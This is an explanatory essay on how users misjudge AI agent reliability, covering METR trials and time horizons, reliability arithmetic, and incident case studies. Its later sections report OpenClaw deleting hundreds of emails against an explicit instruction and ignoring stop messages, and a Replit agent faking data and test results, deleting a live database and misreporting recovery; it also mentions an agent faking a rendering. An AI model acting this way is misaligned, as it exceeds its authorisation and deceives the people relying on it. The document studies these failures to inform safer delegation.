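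The title "AI software engineer" encourages the same mistake. A manager doesn't read every line a competent engineer writes, so the title suggests how much supervision the agent needs as well as what work it does. A user who takes it literally may decide, before seeing the agent do anything, that its work doesn't need checking.

Some evidence suggests that names alone affect what people consider safe. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked more than 2,000 drivers about five driver-assistance systems, giving the name of each system but not the maker. For "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the other names. The survey did not measure how drivers behaved on the road.

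Neither Dixon's work nor this survey tested AI agents. A direct experiment would give two groups of users the same agent, show one group a video of its successes and the other an unselected sample of its attempts, and count how many errors planted in the agent's work each group caught. It should run for several weeks, because the effect of the video might disappear once people have used the agent.

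### Use doesn't always correct expectations

The best evidence on that last point comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, typically about two hours long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, but they could work without AI if they thought it wouldn't help.

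The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though they had expected it to save them time and still believed after the study that it had. Economists and machine-learning researchers who were given a detailed description of the study made even less accurate forecasts of the result.

| | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
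|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured by Becker and colleagues | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long individual tasks would take. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task twice, so a developer who finished a task with AI never saw how long it would have taken without it and could keep believing that AI had saved time. Some also reported that working with AI took less effort, and easier work may feel faster.

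Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' optimism about AI, their deep knowledge of their own code, and the unreliability of the models, since developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They warn that the result may not hold for new projects or unfamiliar code. Using AI was not necessarily a mistake in every case, because someone may reasonably accept slower work if it is less tiring, but the developers believed that AI was making them faster.

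The slowdown is now out of date. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the first results in February (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits the saving was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the trial was missing the work on which AI helps most. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one avoided any that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people from joining.

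Cognition's launch video showed the tasks on which its agent did best, while METR's volunteers kept such tasks out of the trial.

Users' estimates have meanwhile risen much further than the measured effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR expected such a gap, because people use AI for extra tasks, such as making an attractive dashboard, that they wouldn't otherwise have considered worth the time.

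Some of the highest estimates look inflated. Seven people put the increase in value at tenfold or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates than any other group. Knowing about the trial may have corrected their expectations, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do different work.

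A developer could test whether an agent saves them time by flipping a coin before each task to decide whether to use it, then recording how long the task takes. But the 2025 trial needed 246 tasks to distinguish a 19% slowdown from no effect, and each developer contributed only about 15 of them. Fifteen tasks would probably be enough to reveal a threefold speed-up, but not to show whether the agent was saving or wasting a tenth of the developer's day.

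## METR's time horizons and the reliability of long tasks

An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs for the task. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. It gives users an estimate of how often an agent finishes tasks of a given length, which they would otherwise guess from demonstrations and their own experience.

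An agent with a two-hour time horizon fails at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, so a user can't safely hand over a task of that length. The figure is also easy to misread as the time the agent spends working, but agents typically finish several times faster than people do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is based on over a hundred tasks, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric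 mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable times.

METR then runs each agent six times on every task, looks for runs in which the agent cheated the scoring, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, the task length at which S(t) is 0.8, equals h × 4^(−1/β). It can be much shorter than the 50% horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and the 80% horizon was 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

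Someone about to stop checking an agent's work would probably most want to know its 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. Estimating it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time should fail about one task in a hundred, so one broken scoring script in a set of that size would add as many failures as the agent itself.

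The 50% time horizon doesn't show how much a model's reliability varies between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run at about a third, failed on every run at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The November 2026 figures

METR's latest report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would grow tenfold in a year, so a user's opinion of what agents can do goes out of date within months.

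METR needed the harder tasks because its earlier set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The set contained few very long tasks, and METR had only guessed how long people would take on many of them.

Human completion times are a source of error even when METR measures them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis,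 so the speed of improvement is better established than the length of the horizons.

The same proportional increase in human time also doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each task was for AI without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

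METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, which is the main caveat for someone delegating real work. METR compares agents with a new hire or a contractor who has never seen the project, so an experienced employee might do "27 hours" of work much faster. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they score substantially lower when their work is judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The November report included some tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

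Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is enormous. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for matching models and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into METR's hours. But METR also found that agents do worse on messy tasks, so a user should expect less from an agent at work than its horizon suggests.

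### From one step to a hundred

Long tasks are hard because the chance of an error grows with each step. Suppose a task has n steps, the agent gets each one right with probability p, errors are independent, and any error spoils the result. The chance that the whole task comes out right, or its end-to-end reliability, is then p^n. With p = 0.99 and n = 100, it is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 95% end-to-end reliability over 100 steps, p must be the hundredth root of 0.95, which is about 99.95%, or one error in roughly 2,000 steps.

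Agents can also correct their mistakes. If the agent makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs half of these in time, uncorrected errors fall to 0.5% of steps and end-to-end reliability rises to 61%. If it repairs nine in ten, reliability rises to 90%. Better error recovery can therefore improve reliability on a long task as much as a large improvement in the accuracy of each step.

Checking can also introduce errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a paper on human judgement in autonomous systems, notes that models asked to reconsider their answers sometimes replace correct ones with wrong ones. If an agent fixes nine in ten of its errors but also breaks one in every hundred correct steps, about 1.1% of its steps end up wrong and its end-to-end reliability is 33%, slightly worse than without checking. An external signal, such as a failing test, should make this less likely because it gives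 the agent a reason to leave working steps alone.

The assumption that errors are independent is also questionable. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely for models that didn't reason before answering, while a reasoning model's accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. If the first error ruins the task, later errors make no difference to p^n. They matter when the agent can recover, because it then has more errors to repair and a worse record to work from.

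METR counts a run as successful even if the agent made mistakes and fixed them. Its success rates therefore measure end-to-end reliability directly, without anyone having to know the per-step success rate p or decide what counts as a step.

### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of the task (measured in human time) is always the same if it hasn't failed yet. Success then halves with every additional T50, the 50% horizon, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

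S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is p^n with the number of steps, n, proportional to task length. Setting S(t) equal to q gives the length of the longest task an agent completes with probability q, t = T50 × log2(1/q). For q = 0.8 the multiplier is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

METR's measurements agree with this for some AI models but not others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about 55 minutes, which gives a predicted 80% horizon of 18 minutes, and METR's figure was about 20. For GPT-5, the predicted 80% horizon is 44 minutes, but METR reported 25. For OpenAI's o3, it is 30 minutes, but METR reported 20.

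The table applies Ord's formula to a 27-hour horizon. The last column instead uses METR's logistic curve with a β of about 0.81, the value implied by GPT-5's two horizons. Apart from the 27 hours, all the figures are calculated from these models, not measured by METR.

| Success rate | Longest task, constant hazard | Longest task, curve shaped like GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
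| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.9 hours |
| 95% | 2 hours | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 6 minutes |

The two columns differ by a factor of four at 99% reliability, which illustrates why METR is reluctant to publish such figures. In both columns, if a user can tolerate no more than one failure in a hundred, an agent that completes half of all tasks lasting several working days is reliable enough to leave unchecked only on short tasks.

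If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months and the hazard rate is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon will reach 27 hours in about six months, and the 99% horizon will reach it in about 22 months.

Ord has since changed his mind and now thinks the hazard falls as a task goes on. If an agent that had worked for a few hours without failing were unlikely to fail later, the user should review the early work closely and could leave the rest alone.

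*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the time-horizon curve can't support that conclusion. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 100 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. It then completes 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of twenty-hour tasks. Success falls steeply at first and then hardly at all, as it could if the hazard fell during each task. But the hazard here is constant within every task. The curve flattens because the agent fails nearly all the long tasks of the harder kind, so almost all its successes on long tasks are of the easier kind. Zhao proves that a curve like GPT-5's is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during a task.

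Reading the curve as a history of one task also requires the opening steps of a long task to be as easy as they would be on their own. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open-weight models, giving them the same step-by-step problem at two lengths. Asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps both versions shared, and most of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt. The problem was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work. But the result suggests that splitting a long task into separate requests could help, both because the user can check each part and because the agent may do each part better.

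### Doing the same task again

The launch videos in the previous section needed only one success, however many times the company tried. A shop that uses an agent to handle refunds needs it to succeed every time, and an average success rate doesn't show whether it will. Suppose two agents each succeed 60% of the time. One always handles six kinds of refund correctly and fails at four others, while the other has a 60% chance with each kind. If a customer makes the same request eight times, the first agent gets all eight right for six of the ten kinds, while the second has only a 1.7% chance (0.6^8) of getting all eight right for any kind.

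*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring reliability by pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at a task. The benchmark simulates customer service, with a language model playing the customer. The agent must follow company rules and has tools for changing a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. GPT-4o, among the best models then available, completed fewer than half the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%. Those scores are more than two years old, but the measure is still useful.

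To estimate pass^k, researchers run each task several times and calculate what fraction of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. If four of six runs succeed, six of the 15 possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 40%. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

METR's six runs per task allow the same calculation. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. It would be four times shorter if hazard were constant and all tasks of the same length were equally hard. Runs on the same task therefore tend to have the same outcome. In 83% of cases, a model's runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

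This makes a past success more informative when the next job is almost the same, and it means that asking again after a failure often won't help. Because agents perform so unevenly across kinds of work, users can infer little from a success or failure about a different task of the same length.

Consistency is one of four dimensions of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. The others are robustness (how well the agent copes when conditions change), predictability (whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail) and safety (how much damage its failures do). All four come from fields such as aviation, where failures can kill. Rabanser and colleagues argue that making an agent more capable doesn't automatically make it more reliable, so developers should measure the two separately.

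Predictability is especially valuable for delegation. If an agent gets 90 of 100 refunds right and flags the ten doubtful ones for review, a person has to check only those ten. If another agent gets 95 right but doesn't indicate which five are wrong, a person has to check all 100 to find them. Many shops would be better off with the first agent, even though the second is more accurate.

### Judging a chain of steps

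People tend to overestimate the chance that every event in a series will go well. In experiments that the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, participants chose between two bets. The first was on drawing a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. The second was on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red, putting the marble back after each draw. Most people preferred the second bet, although it had a 48% chance of winning (0.9^7) and the first had a 50% chance.

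In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman attributed this to anchoring. People start from the 90% chance of a single success and don't adjust it far enough for the number of draws. Tversky and Kahneman thought this produces unwarranted optimism about plans, because a project such as developing a new product succeeds only if a whole series of things goes right.

Bar-Hillel's participants knew the odds of each draw. Users of an agent rarely know how often its individual steps fail, but they see how short tasks turn out and could anchor on those results. Under the constant-hazard model, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes 95% of two-hour tasks. A user who has watched it complete 19 out of 20 such tasks might then hand over a 27-hour task and expect perhaps an 80% chance of success, when the chance is 50%.

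This is an inference from marbles to agents, and the two situations differ. For instance, users can learn from an agent's failures on long tasks if they notice them. Researchers could easily test for the error by telling people that an agent gets 99 steps in 100 right and can't correct its mistakes, then letting them bet either on the agent completing a 100-step task or on a coin toss. Anyone who bets on the agent would be choosing a 37% chance of winning over a 50% chance.

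### Handing over whole jobs

The Remote Labor Index measures success on whole jobs more directly. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects supplied by freelancers on Upwork, in fields that include architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that each agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. Human reviewers compare the result with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours.

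When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%. In November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A user who hands over such a project should still expect the best of these agents to fail more often than not, and the choice of agent can double the chance of success.

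Some of the earlier progress came from better error recovery. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. The scores therefore depend on the surrounding software and the money spent as well as the model. Someone who gives the same model a single prompt may get worse results.

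In those tests, success did not decline as projects got longer in human time. This conflicts with the pattern in METR's software tasks and limits what a time horizon can tell someone who wants a building drawn or an advertisement animated. The likely reason is agents' jagged reliability. The research organisation Epoch AI also tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

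A 41% success rate can still make delegation worthwhile if the user can recognise bad work quickly. Suppose a project would take 11.5 hours by hand and checking the agent's attempt takes one hour. Delegating it saves an average of 0.413 × 11.5 − 1 hours, or almost four, even if every failed attempt is useless. But judging the work may take professional skill. 新智元 mentions a 3D modelling project in which GPT-5.5 submitted a faked rendering, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. Automated reviewers gave GPT-5.5 almost three times the score that people did. A client who accepted every delivery from Fable 5.2 because it looked good would get unacceptable work on about six projects in ten.

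## An inbox deleted after a successful trial

Someone who doesn't know how reliable an agent is can try it on a small job first. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, did this in early 2026 with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions by chat message. For weeks it handled a small "toy" inbox well. She then used it on her real inbox, where it trashed or archived hundreds of emails without the approval she had told it to wait for.

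*The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that her 23 February post about it had close to 10 million views by early March. The job was an ordinary one for OpenClaw. Ahmed notes that the first promise on its website was that it "clears your inbox".

### What happened

Yue had asked the agent to look through the real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". Willison reposted her explanation and described her screenshot of the chat. The screenshot shows the agent running a command to trash everything from before 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep, with the comment "Nuclear option". At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't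 stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed its processes.

Afterwards Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule about approval. It replied that it did and had violated it, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her question repeated the rule, so the model could have produced this reply whether or not the rule had been in its input an hour earlier. The reply is therefore compatible with Yue's explanation that the agent had lost the instruction, even though it seems to contradict it.

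The screenshots support the sequence of commands and messages, but the weeks of success and the cause of the failure come from Yue's own account. CoClaw, a site about OpenClaw, notes that the product's documentation doesn't independently confirm her explanation. Yue herself wasn't sure of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files, and that she told another user she might have missed one.

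Some retellings exaggerated the damage. The researcher Kate Crawford told an industry conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", but the agent's message mentioned hundreds of emails. Yue may also have been able to recover much of the mail, because the command in the screenshot moved it to the trash.

### How an instruction can disappear

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. An agent's window has to hold the emails it has opened as well as its conversation with the user. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the conversation. A model summarises the older part, and the agent continues from the summary and the most recent messages. According to *Compaction*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, this happens automatically by default. The full history stays on disk, but the model no longer receives the older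 messages.

Suppose the software compacts at 150,000 tokens and an average email takes up 500. A test inbox of 50 emails uses 25,000 tokens, so a trial that starts afresh each day could run for a year without compaction. In an inbox of several thousand emails, compaction comes after about 300. By then the request to wait for approval is one short sentence in a very long text, and the summary may leave it out. Yue believes this happened to her.

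In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested her explanation by recreating the situation. They gave an agent running on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b an inbox, tools to list, read and delete mail, and the instruction not to act until told to. They compacted the conversation once it exceeded 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue", which didn't authorise deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails after it in 30 of them.

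The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. Losing the instruction made a violation much more likely. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped it (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it (8%). Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary could also misstate the task. In one session, it described the job as deleting promotional mail, when the user had asked only for suggestions. The 100 sessions combined 20 random seeds with five wordings of the "continue" message, so they are not 100 independent trials and the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

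The problem extends beyond email. Across chats, tool use and long research tasks, the summaries kept an average of 17% of the instructions that limited how a task should proceed. Far more survived in short sessions, including about 90% in tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens. Calling an instruction important helped somewhat, but most were still lost in long sessions. The one proprietary model in the study, GPT-5.4-mini, kept from 7% to 98% depending on the kind of session, and larger models may do better. A second study, by Chen, covered seven families of models. According to a blog post summarising it (Vaughan, 2026), agents never broke a policy that was in full view but broke it 30% of the time after compaction, and up to 59% for some models.

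*Lost in Context Compaction* also tried a remedy. A small model picked out the user's standing instructions as they arrived and kept them in a separate list, which the software attached to every summary. More than 90% of the instructions then survived, and the agents complied with 93% to 96% of them in a multiple-choice test. OpenClaw has since moved in this direction by reserving a quarter of the summariser's input for the user's older messages and keeping a copy of the active request. But its documentation still calls the fallback for failed summaries "deliberately lossy".

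### Limits outside the model

Even if an instruction survives compaction, the model can still fail to follow it. If Yue had given OpenClaw a read-only token for her real inbox, the mail server would have rejected every deletion, whatever the summary left out. She would have lost nothing by this, since she only wanted suggestions at that stage. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she was also having the agent archive old mail in other accounts, which did require write access, but users can set access separately for each account.

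According to CoClaw, OpenClaw also documented a tool called Lobster, which runs no part of a plan until the user approves it. It isn't known whether Yue was using it. Ordinary software would enforce the pause, so it would not depend on the model retaining an instruction.

The messages to stop failed for a similar reason. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw's software, not the model, handles a message consisting only of the word "stop". Her messages were longer, so the software presumably passed them to the model as ordinary text. According to OpenClaw's release notes (2026), version 2026.2.24, which came out within days, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent, as commands that halt the agent. Her other message, "Stop don't do anything", would apparently still not work, because the software requires one of the listed phrases on its own. Someone watching their emails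 disappear shouldn't have to guess the right words, so a stop button on the phone would be safer.

### How people generalise from success

Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the workflow had worked well for weeks on the toy inbox. Two studies measure how people make this kind of inference.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people to estimate the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly. They then showed each person how a model had answered a different question and asked for a new estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, ranging from law to logic puzzles, in two standard benchmarks. The survey produced 18,972 pairs of estimates.

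For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate at all, but the changes they did make were regular enough for a small language model to predict. It predicted a change with probability 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. People also tended to assume that a model that gets an easy question wrong will get a harder one wrong too. That assumption is reasonable for a human student but less so for a language model. Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical puzzle.

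A more capable model can therefore give its users worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If users give the first model only arithmetic, it gets everything right. If they conclude that the second is good at mathematics generally and give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it gets a third of them wrong.

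To see whether this happens with real models, they scored eight of them by how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers. If y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the person's belief that the answer will be correct, the score for one question is

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

A larger α puts more weight on the questions the model gets wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α), so the threshold is 50% for α = 1 and 99% for α = 99. With scores rescaled so that a perfect match is 1, GPT-4 came first at the 50% threshold, with 0.569. At the 99% threshold it came last, with 0.379, behind much weaker models such as Alpaca, with 0.392.

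That last gap is tiny, and the calculation used 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 misled people more than Alpaca did. The low scores of all eight models are more informative. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong. People would still have put every model's chance of answering those questions correctly at a little over 60%, so they had very little idea where the errors were.

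These people saw one answer at a time and delegated nothing. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) gave 240 people 30 tasks each. They checked grammar, planned a day's travel and answered questions about pictures, ten times each and in varying order. For each task, they chose whether to answer themselves or let a simulated AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. Nobody told them that the AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

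People who finished one task believing the AI to be 10 points more accurate started the next believing it to be 3 to 4 points more accurate. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, which seems too strict. A system that does well on one task may well be better made in general, and participants could not have known that the experimenters had set each accuracy separately. Still, the finding shows that people's impression of an AI from one kind of work influences what they expect of it in another.

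Within a task, participants changed their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose someone thinks the AI is 80% accurate and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen it succeed in 8 of 10 attempts. One failure should lower their estimate to 8/11, or 73%. A typical participant would have lowered it to about 76%. After a long run of successes, a user like this needs to see several failures before expecting much less of an agent, and an agent that deletes mail can do a lot of damage in the meantime.

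### Jagged reliability

These inferences would do less harm if agents failed where people expect them to. The best-known evidence that AI doesn't is a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues have since published it in a journal as *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some also had an introduction to writing prompts.

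On 18 product development and launch tasks, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more work, finished 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. They did better without AI on another task, which required combining a spreadsheet with interview notes to give the right advice on a business problem. Business Data Solutions' summary of the experiment, *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), reports 84.5% correct answers without AI and 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups that had it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the uneven boundary between tasks where AI helps and tasks where it doesn't the "jagged frontier". They chose the business problem because GPT-4 would get it wrong, so the experiment can't show how common such tasks are, but it does show that skilled professionals may not notice when they are working on one.

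GPT-4 is long out of date, and the boundary has moved a great deal. In 2023, people scored 92% on GAIA, a benchmark of questions conceptually simple for humans, while GPT-4 with plug-ins scored 15%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that agents have since improved substantially on GAIA, but it also cites only a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks.

It is harder to say whether the boundary has also become smoother. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still calls AI capabilities "jagged" because leading systems excel on difficult benchmarks but fail at some basic tasks and have trouble with unfamiliar interfaces. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) describes systematic study of this unevenness as still at an early stage, so no one has a good measure of the trend. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), small changes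 in wording, formatting or context length can turn success into failure. Length may have been the main difference between Yue's two inboxes.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends testing each new model on tasks that an earlier one couldn't do. Tasks that used to succeed also need retesting, because a new model, or a change in how the software writes its summaries, may cause new failures.

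### What makes a trial good evidence

If every run has the same chance of failing, thirty successful runs in a row rule out a failure rate above about 10% with 95% confidence (0.9^30 is roughly 4%). But this applies only to runs like those in the trial. If the toy inbox never filled the context window, even a thousand successes would not be evidence of how the agent behaves after compaction.

A trial therefore has to match the size of the real task within a single session, because weeks of short sessions can't substitute for a long one. Long tasks also give errors more chances to accumulate, as the time-horizon measurements show. If the 30% failure rate from the recreated inbox applied to Yue's agent, ten sessions long enough to trigger compaction would have had a 97% chance of exposing the problem.

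*Permissions* are harder to match, because a trial with full access to the real inbox carries the risk it is meant to avoid. The user can instead run the agent on the real inbox with a read-only token and log every request. If the agent tries to delete something without approval, the server rejects the request and the user can see the attempt in the log. The first attempt is the most informative, since the agent may behave differently after a refusal. Alternatively, the user can give the agent full access to a copy of the inbox.

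The consequences of errors in the trial should also be similar to those in the real inbox, or at least visible. Losing a message from a toy inbox matters little, so a user may not notice that the agent has made a poor choice. A copy of the real inbox, with a list of twenty emails that must be kept, would reveal such errors. The user could also use the copy to practise stopping the agent from a phone, in whatever words come to mind. Much of this is unnecessary if the mail program can undo everything the agent does.

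Yue was more careful than many users. She ran a trial, told the agent to wait for approval and removed instructions that might have made it too quick to act. Unlike the complacent people in the flight simulator, who missed failures because they were looking elsewhere, she noticed the deletions while they were happening. But neither her instructions nor her orders to stop restricted what the agent could do to her mail. The instructions worked only if the model read and followed them, and the orders only if the software recognised the wording.

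Expertise in alignment, which concerns how models behave, may not help much with a fault in the software that shortens their conversations. Such expertise may even raise expectations slightly. Participants in Biswas and colleagues' experiment who scored a point higher on a test of AI literacy initially believed the AI to be about 2 points more accurate. Yue misjudged how much her trial had shown, and she gave the agent more access than it needed to produce a list of suggestions. OpenClaw's developers share the responsibility, because their product could drop a user's safety instruction and continue the task without it.

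## Replit's deleted database and work the user cannot check

Unlike Yue, who could see her emails disappearing, people who have an agent write software they can't read may see nothing wrong, because most of what they know about the work comes from the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who doesn't write code, was building an application for his company SaaStr, which runs a community and events for software entrepreneurs. He did it entirely through the agent on Replit, an online platform for making software. The agent invented data and test results, deleted the live database, and then wrongly told him that nobody could restore it.

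People call this way of working "vibe coding". The user describes what the software should do, and in the purest form never looks at the code.

### Nine days in July

Lemkin posted about the project on X as he worked, and *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) arranges the posts by date. Lemkin started on 10 July. Two days later he was spending about 80% of his time on testing, clicking around the application to look for bugs. On 13 July he noticed that the agent had put fictional people in the database and overwritten data without asking. On 16 July the agent admitted that it had produced test results from values written into the code instead of real data.

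He was still enjoying himself. In a 17 July post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. He had run up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days.

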